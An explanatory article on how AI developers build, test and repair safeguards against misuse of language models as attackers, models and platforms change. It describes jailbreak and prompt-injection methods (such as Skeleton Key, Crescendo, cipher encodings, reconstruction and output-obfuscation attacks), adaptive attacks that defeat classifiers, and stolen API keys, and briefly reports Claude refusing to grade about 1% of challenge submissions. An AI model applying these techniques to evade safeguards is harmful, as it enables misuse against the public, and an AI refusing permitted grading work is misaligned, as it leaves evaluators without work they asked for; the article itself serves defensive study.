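# How AI companies keep safeguards against misuse working as attackers, models and platforms change

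## What safeguards does an AI company use, and what can make one stop working?

Companies such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sell access to large language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Some people use these abilities to commit fraud or break into computer networks, and developers worry that someone will use them to make a biological weapon. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse of an AI product harder, whether it is part of the model, the software around it or the company's procedures. Companies normally use several at once. In *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says its members combine safeguards in layers because they do not trust any single one.

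In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models, sorts safeguards into three types by purpose. System safeguards stop people who can use a model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards stop people who would misuse the model from using it at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two types effective over time. The institute advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly, because those that are strong enough at release can become too weak later, for example when people find new ways round them.

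### The layers a request passes through

The technology stack is everything between a user's request and the reply: the model, its settings, the classifiers, the routing and logging software, and the products that run on them. Requests arrive through entry points, which include the company's own app, the programming interface (API) that other firms' software uses to call the model, cloud companies that resell access, and the tools that contractors use.

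The innermost safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Initial training on text gives a model broad abilities but no built-in safety rules, so developers then train it on examples of refusals and reward answers preferred by human raters or by another AI system applying written principles. Because the refusals are part of the model, they apply however people access it. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that this training changes the model's surface behaviour without removing the underlying capability. If a company lets customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo the refusals.

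Someone without that kind of access can try a jailbreak, a way of prompting an AI system that gets past its safeguards. Typical methods are to rephrase the request, break it into steps or place it in an innocent-looking context. A universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a domain. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic assumed that a person without expert training who wanted to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that worked only once would be of little use to them. Anthropic acknowledged some uncertainty, since a user might get a complete plan in one short session and carry it out alone.

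Classifiers are automated systems, separate from the main model, that check requests or replies and block or flag harmful ones. The simplest kind is an ordinary language model instructed to judge whether a text is harmful. It is easy to set up, but running it on every message costs money and slows the reply. A model trained specially for the job, such as Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which learn from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, is usually cheaper to run. A probe is cheaper still. It is a small classifier that works on the main model's internal calculations instead of its words. Responses to a detection also vary. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that when a classifier detects a likely request for spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that guides the model's behavior. In a narrow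 set of cases, it stops the reply entirely.

A stricter classifier blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, which are called false positives. Companies therefore cannot simply use the strictest setting for every classifier. Before releasing its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

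Offline monitoring is the review of recorded conversations after the reply has gone out. It cannot prevent that reply, but it lets a company run larger and slower classifiers than it could while a user waits. Anthropic uses them to find jailbreaks that people are already using. Offline monitoring can also cover several conversations together, which helps because a request split into harmless-looking pieces may pass a classifier that checks each piece separately. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can reveal an account whose behaviour looks harmful only in aggregate. Offline monitoring works only if the company has kept the records.

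Account and access controls determine who can use which abilities. They include identity checks, warnings, bans and releases to small groups of testers, and they can tighten or loosen the other layers. For example, OpenAI has its model refuse a wider range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. Anthropic lets some customers use models without the real-time classifiers if their legitimate work requires it, after checking them by hand. This makes those customers' API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, a target for thieves, because anyone who steals one also gets the exemption. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys on sale.

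Human reviewers handle cases that software cannot settle. At Microsoft, for instance, authorised employees review content from the Azure OpenAI Service when the automated system flags it with too little confidence or the context is complicated. People are better than current classifiers at judging the grey areas of a policy, according to the Frontier Model Forum, but they are slow, and reading users' messages raises privacy problems. They can also read only a small fraction of the text. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models work with.

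### Who is responsible for which layer

Companies publish little about how they divide this work internally, but it generally falls to three groups. A trust and safety team writes the rules of use, decides what the classifiers should block, investigates abuse and closes accounts. Product teams own the apps and features, so they decide when a new entry point opens and what the model can do there. Infrastructure teams own the servers, routing and logs, so their work determines whether a request reaches a classifier and whether a record of it survives for later review.

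Anthropic's trust and safety team, called Safeguards, includes specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The team has to work with the fine-tuning teams on trained refusals, because those teams can adjust the rewards the model receives in training. Safeguards also tests the company's rules with outside experts, and Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes regular updates to the rules and classifiers based on how people use the models.

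This arrangement works best when everyone can see that a launch raises a safety question. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its evaluators found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam, so the company built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. Changes that look purely technical are more dangerous. An engineer who gives an internal tool a faster connection to the model may not know that the old connection ran through a classifier, and the trust and safety team may not know that the new one exists. The result is a safety regression, a loss of protection caused by a change made for another reason. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its safety goals need different departments to coordinate across reporting lines, and says that it publishes the goals partly to force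 that coordination.

Some of the responsibility lies with businesses that build products on Claude, because Anthropic may see only a business's account and not the individuals using its product. Anthropic therefore advises these businesses to store an ID with every call to the model, and to consider giving each user an ID, so that they can trace misuse to a person.

### The attacker, the model and the platform

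Safeguards stop working because the attacker changes, the model changes or the platform changes.

A safeguard can stop working because attackers change, even if the company changes nothing. An adaptive attacker studies a particular safeguard and adjusts their method to defeat it, and once they publish a method that works, others can copy it without any skill. When Anthropic introduced its classifiers in 2025, it noted that few language models had anything similar, so attackers had not yet had much reason to learn how to beat them. It expected both attackers and its own staff to improve, and did not predict which side would gain the advantage. Anthropic was no more confident by October 2026, when it last updated its roadmap. In it, the company commits to maintaining the rigour of its safeguards but says that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

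Replacing the model affects some safeguards more than others. The new model has its own trained refusals, which may be better or worse than the old model's. Probes work on one particular model's internal calculations, so developers generally have to retrain them for each new version, though the Frontier Model Forum says this can be quick. A classifier that reads only text can be reused, but it has to be tested to find out how well it handles the new model's answers. A jailbreak can also do more damage on a more capable model, even if it succeeds no more often than before. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

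The platform is the rest of the technology stack. It changes when a product team opens an entry point, when engineers reroute traffic or stop recording part of it, and when a server fails. Anthropic counts jailbreaks that result from infrastructure failures as genuine vulnerabilities. If the classifiers that check replies went down and the model answered harmful requests in the meantime, Anthropic would treat this as similar to, but somewhat worse than, a universal jailbreak being available for the same period. Gaps in safeguards can also last much longer than an outage. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that one gap at Anthropic ran from May 2025 to April 2026.

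### An invented example

The effect of a platform change is easy to underestimate, and some made-up numbers help to show why. Suppose that a product receives 1,000 harmful requests in a week. Its classifier has a coverage of 98%, coverage being the share of requests that a safeguard actually examines. Its catch rate is 95%: of the harmful requests that it examines, it stops that share. (Anthropic's 2025 report uses "coverage" differently, for the range of harmful topics that a classifier blocks.) The number of requests stopped is the total multiplied by both shares:

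1,000 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 931

Now the product team launches an entry point whose requests bypass the classifier, and coverage falls to 80%. The classifier stops 1,000 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 760 harmful requests, so 240 get past, up from 69. A test of the classifier would still measure a catch rate of 95%, because the classifier itself hasn't changed.

Even that figure is probably too low, because it was calculated as if harmful requests were spread across the entry points in the same way as ordinary ones. Attackers, unlike ordinary users, have a reason to prefer the entry point without a classifier, and they will move to it as they discover it. The last row of the table shows the result if half of the harmful requests have moved and the classifier examines all the others.

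| Invented situation | Harmful requests examined | Stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new entry point | 980 | 931 | 69 |
| After it opens, attackers behave as before | 800 | 760 | 240 |
| Half of the harmful requests use it | 500 | 475 | 525 |

If every attacker moved somewhere the classifier doesn't cover, it would stop no attacks. The company might see little sign of this in its figures. Coverage could stay near 80% of all traffic, because most traffic is harmless and would not move. The number of blocked requests would fall, but a manager could easily mistake that for a fall in attacks.

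The classifier is only one layer, and the model would still refuse some of the 525 requests. Offline monitoring might find others, provided that the new entry point keeps records. If the engineers left out logging as well as the classifier, neither the classifier nor offline monitoring would work there. This is a good reason to test safeguards together as well as individually, since the Frontier Model Forum notes that parts which work correctly in isolation can still leave a weakness when combined.

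### How long a test result stays true

The catch rate in the example was measured accurately but no longer describes the product. Real test results have the same limitation. Much of the evidence about safeguards comes from red teaming, which means authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses. In one public challenge, Anthropic set eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four managed all eight, and they needed about 50 hours each on average. This is good evidence that those classifiers were hard to beat, but Anthropic put different ones into its products. These were smaller and tuned to produce fewer false positives, so Anthropic cautioned that they might be less robust. It also replayed a set of earlier successful attacks against a newer version, which blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for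 an older version. This result is reassuring about known attacks, but it cannot show how well someone who had studied the new version would do.

OpenAI's jailbreak scores need careful interpretation. In its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety testing, explains that attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests specifically to defeat earlier models, so a low score for an earlier model was to be expected. OpenAI also ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers used with it in the product, so the scores measure only one layer of the safeguards. OpenAI advises against comparing scores across its older system cards in general, because the policies, test questions and grading methods have changed.

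How well a safeguard works depends on the model it protects, the ways people can access that model, and what attackers know. A safety case makes these conditions explicit. It is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Anthropic's 2025 report follows this approach, and the company committed to reviewing the report's assumptions before it deploys a substantially different model, puts an existing model into a new kind of product, or offers a new form of access such as fine-tuning. The company schedules those changes itself, but attackers can find new methods without its knowledge. It therefore has to keep looking for them through continued red teaming, payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks, and searches of the forums and black markets where people trade them.

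## Why does a safeguard weaken once attackers can study it?

A company has to choose its safeguards before it knows which attacks they will face, while attackers can study how those safeguards respond before choosing their methods.

The company trains a model or classifier on the attacks it knows about, decides how strict to make it and puts it into the product. Until the next update, the safeguard treats every user's requests in much the same way. An attacker can send a harmful request, see whether the system refuses, change the wording and try again. Each failed attempt costs very little and tells the attacker something about what the safeguard blocks. The company has to stop all of these attempts, but the attacker needs only one to work. If every attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, then the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

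1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives an idea of how large p is. In a public red-teaming contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, people sent AI models about 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% got past the models' safeguards. The rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. According to the formula, an attacker would need six attempts to have a better than even chance of at least one success against Nemotron, and 231 against GPT-6.1 Terra. With 1,000 attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the chance would be 95%. Real attempts are not independent, however. An attacker who learns from failures needs fewer attempts, while a company that notices hundreds of suspicious requests can close the account before one works.

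In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, automated attackers repeatedly try to get unsafe help from the model, talking to it over several turns and adjusting to its answers. The model passes at a given number of attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models. This test leaves out the product's classifiers, as do OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests.

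Most people are not good at finding jailbreaks. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants in Gray Swan's contest broke any model. The rest could still use a method someone else had published, until the company fixed the weakness.

### Earlier work on spam and social networks

Researchers studied this problem long before today's chatbots. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between the filter and the spammer. An ordinary filter learns from past spam and works badly when spammers rewrite their messages to avoid it. They rated how burdensome each possible change would be for a spammer, worked out the least burdensome way to fool the filter, and built one that anticipated those changes. It did much better than an ordinary filter in their experiments, but the method relies on knowing what spammers can change and how much of a burden each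 change is.

*Facebook Immune System* (2011), by Tao Stein and colleagues at Facebook, described the contest as a cycle in which someone attacks, the company detects the attack and responds, and the attacker changes method and tries again. The company wants to detect attacks quickly and make the attacker's next change as slow as possible. Attackers take longer to adapt when they can't tell how the company has responded. An AI company has difficulty hiding its response, because a refusal immediately reveals that an attempt has failed. Offline monitoring reveals less, because attackers see nothing until the company acts on what it finds.

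### Tests with fixed and adaptive attacks

Developers have often tested language model safeguards against attackers who do not adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 defences. The developers of most of them had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The paper criticised the common practice of replaying a fixed list of prompts that worked against older models. It also criticised developers who run general-purpose attack software with little computing power and don't adapt it to the defence, which is also common.

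Nasr and colleagues used attacks that improved through feedback. A program proposed prompts, scored how well they worked against the defence, kept the best and used them to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model wrote variations on the most successful prompts. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model, rewarding it for prompts that came closer to working. They also held an online contest with more than 500 human attackers.

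Only two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks. The researchers tested the other ten against prompt injections, instructions planted in material an AI system reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task.

| How the defence works | Success rate of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Adds or rearranges instructions to the model | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 96–98% |
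| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Checks text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| Uses a check that attackers are not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case; MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 96% of the time here, compared with a reported 2% on a standard, fixed set of attacks. MELON runs the model a second time with a different, hidden instruction and looks for actions that appear in both runs. Keeping this design secret gave only limited protection, because attackers who knew nothing about it still succeeded 76% of the time. Human contestants collectively broke every scenario in a set where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

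These results are strong evidence against relying on fixed tests, but weaker evidence about commercial products. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could fail, and did not measure how hard it was to break. They mostly tested the defences one at a time, although they also got past combinations of detectors. Their automated attack on the detectors received each detector's confidence score, which a company need not show its users. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

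### The cost of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, has tried to estimate how much it costs to break the safeguards of commercial models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested models in June and July 2026 through their companies' APIs, where classifiers and other safeguards can operate alongside the model's own refusals.

The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The blocks include fictional settings, false claims of authority and ways of disguising text, and can form more than 100 million combinations. The team picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500.

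The harmful requests covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Testing every combination on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the team tested in three stages. Each combination first had to work on at least four of eight sampled requests in a field, then on at least 12 of 24 new ones. The team then tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the field and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them.

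| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a big difference for the two weaker models. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's, even though the expert had not tailored them to any particular model. The two methods tended to succeed in the same fields, so the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively.

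The dollar figures depend on how they are calculated. The $58 is what the team spent testing random combinations on Grok 4.5, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For cyber requests alone, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost at $24. But Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak and confirm that it was reliable, accounting for the many successful combinations that were near-copies of each other. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, that estimate was $206. The four models ranked in the same order under every setting the team tried.

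The $14,000 figure comes from a statistical rule. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, one can be 95% confident that no more than about three in every 1,000 would work. This gives a minimum expected cost for continuing the same kind of search, but not for using a different method.

Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adjust to the model's responses, the kind that Nasr and colleagues found so effective. They did so because of the cost, while acknowledging that such attacks can work particularly well against the strongest models. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore show good resistance to new combinations of familiar methods, but they don't show that an adaptive attacker would fail. The automated grading also missed about 24% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers identified in a sample, and nobody checked whether the models' harmful answers were accurate.

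Even the weaker models did well in biology, where the estimated cost of finding and confirming a jailbreak was above $14,000 for all four models. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3, but none worked on Grok 4.5, which was no better protected than Grok 4.3 in the other four fields. FAR.AI says known defences could fix all the weaknesses it found, and it has published a minimum standard based on those defences.

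### Hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. The institute's expert broke the older model's biological safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. Breaking the newer model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer, but it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

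The improvement was uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads the UK AI Security Institute's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological requests but about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Results also varied between companies, with some models taking about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. More capable models were not much harder to break, and the institute found that scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. It attributes the gains mainly to the effort companies put into their defences.

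Cyber safeguards may be catching up with biological ones. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* probably refers to the same attack, which worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including those in which the model carried out tasks over several steps.

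FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5 at the end of June and found no universal jailbreaks in any field. OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards by then, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, they are what we would expect if a model resists a large collection of prepared attacks but not a specialist who spends a day studying it.

### How real attackers adapted

Evidence about actual misuse is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes only the most notable cases that Anthropic detected, so the attackers who adapted most successfully may be missing.

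A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malicious software, and to rewrite the software until they no longer did. In the past, a new detection rule would force attackers to spend time building new tools, but this group could automate most of that work. The group was adapting to its victims' security products rather than to Claude's safeguards, but its process closely resembles the one Nasr and colleagues used, which also relied on automated feedback after each failure.

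Other attackers used stolen access. Anthropic suspects that several were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They stole AI API keys from one of their victims and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Account bans and identity checks are less useful here because the misuse appears under a legitimate customer's name.

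Successful methods also spread. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group used AI to carry out much of a cyberattack without human direction. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same method used by every type of attacker it investigated, including people working alone, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of the method.

Almost all detected misuse involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving the more capable Fable or Mythos models was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another on its answers. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful cyber work. Attackers may therefore have chosen models with weaker protection, but the same pattern would appear if misuse of the more capable models had escaped detection.

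### Lasting protection or higher costs

One interpretation of this evidence is that lasting robustness is unattainable. The adaptive attacks broke or badly weakened all 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and the British testers have broken every system they have examined. People can phrase a harmful request in an almost unlimited number of ways, and a test can cover only some of them. Nasr and colleagues therefore argue that a test can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust. Davies says that attackers have become more sophisticated each time defenders made progress, and that the field is "a long way from cracking it".

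No safeguard has yet withstood determined specialists in a public test. A robust safeguard may still be possible, but a company would be unwise to assume that it has one.

The other interpretation is that making attacks harder is valuable even if some still succeed. An increase from 10 minutes to seven hours could stop someone with little skill or patience, though not an intelligence agency, and it gives the company more time to notice the attempts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and techniques such as Rapid Response aim to speed this up. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has become more hopeful, though he still considers today's safeguards breakable. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview by The Cognitive Revolution, introduces him as having been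 "until recently fairly bearish" about defences against this kind of misuse.

Making a model harder to misuse helps less if attackers have an easier alternative. Someone who fails with Claude Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5, or an open-weight model, which users can download and run without the developer's classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. It sees strong safeguards on leading models as a way to delay the misuse of new abilities while governments and others prepare. On that view, a safeguard that eventually fails can still be useful if it lasts long enough for them to prepare.

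Measurements of the time and money needed to find a jailbreak are also less certain than they look. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Expert hours depend on the expert, and FAR.AI's prices assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools. The measured increase is still too large to be explained by these problems alone, at least for biological requests to the best-protected models. But it applies only to finding a new jailbreak, and an attacker can copy a published one with almost no time or money.

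## How is a newly discovered attack turned into a new protection?

Published jailbreaks are easy to copy, so how quickly a company repairs its safeguards matters, as well as how hard attacks are to find. In each repair cycle, the company confirms that the attack works, generates variants of it, and retrains or adjusts a safeguard to stop them. It then tests the new version on variants left out of the training and on harmless traffic, releases it gradually, and monitors the result.

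Companies confirm an attack by checking the quality of the reply, because a jailbreak can produce one that is too vague or inaccurate to help anyone. They automate much of this checking. In the public challenge described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Claude compared each reply with one from a model without safeguards. This grading had faults. Claude refused to grade about 1% of the submissions, and Anthropic regraded the work of two participants who had failed only the last question.

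Safeguards can change at two speeds. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco, a networking and security company, protects its customers' AI applications. Analysts first write a rule that blocks text matching the pattern of the new attack. Software also applies the attack method to many other harmful requests to create examples for retraining the company's classifiers. Retraining takes longer, but a classifier recognises reworded attacks better than a rule does. *CAITLYN* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement against prompt injections, with a fast filter for live traffic and a slower system that studies attacks the filter may have missed and writes new defences against them.

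### Rapid Response

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked how much protection a company can gain from seeing a new jailbreak only once. Attackers had publicly broken even some of the best defences within hours of their release. The researchers proposed watching for new jailbreaks and quickly blocking the whole class each one belongs to, instead of looking for a defence that would stop everything. This is close to the cycle Facebook described in 2011, applied to language models.

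The benchmark RapidResponseBench uses six published jailbreak strategies. For each one, a defence learns from a few successful examples. The benchmark then tests the defence on new attacks of the same type and on a variation it has not seen, to simulate an attacker who modifies the jailbreak after a fix.

| Strategy | How it works | Unseen variation |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the prompt until it works | Adds translated words, random characters and misspellings |
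| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program for the model to complete | Hides it in a paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells it to begin by agreeing |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Moves towards the harmful topic over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request with a Caesar cipher or ASCII numbers | Uses Morse code |

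A handful of examples is too few to train a classifier well, so the researchers had a language model imitate them. It summarised how an example worked, then wrote similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each strategy. Peng and colleagues call this "jailbreak proliferation". They compared five ways of using the results:

- Regex: a language model writes text patterns that match the attacks, and a filter blocks any prompt that fits them.
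- Guard fine-tuning: the researchers train a classifier further on the attacks and on harmless prompts.
- Embedding: software turns each prompt into a list of numbers representing its content, and a simple statistical model separates attacks from harmless prompts.
- Guard few-shot: the classifier receives the five most similar known attacks along with each new prompt.
- Defense prompt: a language model writes protective text, which the system adds to the end of the user's prompt.

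Guard fine-tuning worked best. Given one example of each attack strategy, it cut the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer by a factor of more than 240 for attacks of the same type and more than 15 for the unseen variations. These figures are averages across three protected models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

When the researchers fine-tuned the classifier on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they used all the imitations. Regex also did well against familiar attacks but lost much more of its effectiveness against the variations, as one would expect of a method that matches particular wording.

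All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts, though guard fine-tuning increased refusals very little. Its increase may be small partly because the training included harmless prompts from WildChat, the collection of real conversations that the researchers also used to measure refusals. The increase might be larger on different traffic.

The experiment begins after someone has noticed the attack, and it assumes that a company can identify harmful answers after sending them. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that rapid response is a poor defence if a single answer can cause serious harm. It suits misuse that takes many exchanges, because the company has time to intervene. The researchers also chose the variations in advance, so an attacker who could test the repaired system repeatedly, or who knew how the repair worked, might do better than the 15-fold figure suggests.

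### Safeguards that keep learning

Later research has tried to make the cycle continuous. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that a fixed classifier could stop as few as 12% of jailbreaks of a kind it hadn't been trained on. The proposed system treats unusual prompts as possible new attacks and learns from them. It needed a median of two updates to stop all the attacks in the paper's tests, half as many as LlamaGuard, a widely used classifier, needed with the same kind of training.

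In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) started one version of their system with no stored knowledge of attacks. Its detection score rose from 0.033 to 0.800 after an average of about 90 adversarial prompts. This is fast, but a company would prefer not to get those prompts from successful attacks. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) argues for such systems by showing that adaptive attacks defeat static safeguards.

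Repeated updates can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on new examples loses what it learned from older ones. An attacker could then succeed with a jailbreak that the company had already fixed. *COPA* (2026) addresses this for prompt injections by mixing earlier attacks into each round of training, giving priority to those the model still handles badly. A company also needs to rerun old attacks after each update, because testing only the latest one would not reveal the forgetting.

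### Classifiers built from written rules

Constitutional classifiers, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, can be trained before anyone has collected many real attacks. The company writes a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden kinds, such as recipes for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to write large numbers of prompts and replies of each kind. Software translates these into other languages and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies. The training data also includes a fixed set of harmless questions to reduce false positives.

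If a company changes its rules about content, it can generate new examples and train a new classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presents this flexibility as a way to keep up with new threats. Changing the rules helps most when the company wants to cover a new subject. When attackers invent a new disguise for a subject the rules already cover, the rules may already be right, and the company needs to add the disguise to its training examples.

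In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, 183 people failed to find a universal jailbreak for an early prototype of Anthropic's classifiers, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations, and required 23.7% more computation.

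During the week-long public challenge, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged so that participants could study them. The results therefore show how long the safeguard lasted without repairs. No one completed the challenge in the first five days. Four people later got through all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that only one of them had a clearly universal jailbreak.

### The next generation

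*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through something harmless, such as a computer program, and tells the model to reassemble them. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker tells the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so a classifier that reads only the reply may find nothing wrong.

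These attacks often make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of questions correctly on a difficult science test, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were not reassured, because the difference between the two scores suggested that someone could find a third attack that did less damage.

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the prompt that produced it. Red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often as before, but the new classifier used 50% more computation than the earlier pair. To reduce computation, the researchers added a less compute-intensive first classifier that screens all traffic and passes on only suspicious exchanges. A false alarm at this stage causes a second check instead of a refusal, so the first classifier can be oversensitive.

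In the final version, a probe screens traffic with almost no extra computation and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system combines their scores. This works better than combining two ordinary classifiers because the probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes.

| | First generation | Next generation |
|---|---|---|
| What the classifiers check | Prompts and replies separately | Each reply together with its prompt |
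| Traffic that gets the expensive check | All | About 5.5% |
| Extra computation | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% in total |
| Serious vulnerabilities found | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The saving in computation is large and well supported, but the size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems directly, their version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Anthropic had evidently reduced refusals substantially before introducing the new design.

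The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. A serious vulnerability here means one attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. At the older system's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts. If vulnerabilities occurred at random, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time even without any improvement. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in roughly 1,700 hours of testing. However, the paid participants had not found one against the intermediate two-stage design either, and outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

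### Repairing one attack or a whole class

The exchange classifier is an example of redesigning a safeguard instead of patching it. More training examples might have helped the old classifiers recognise particular code words, but the reply classifier would still have lacked the prompt, which it needed to interpret new code words.

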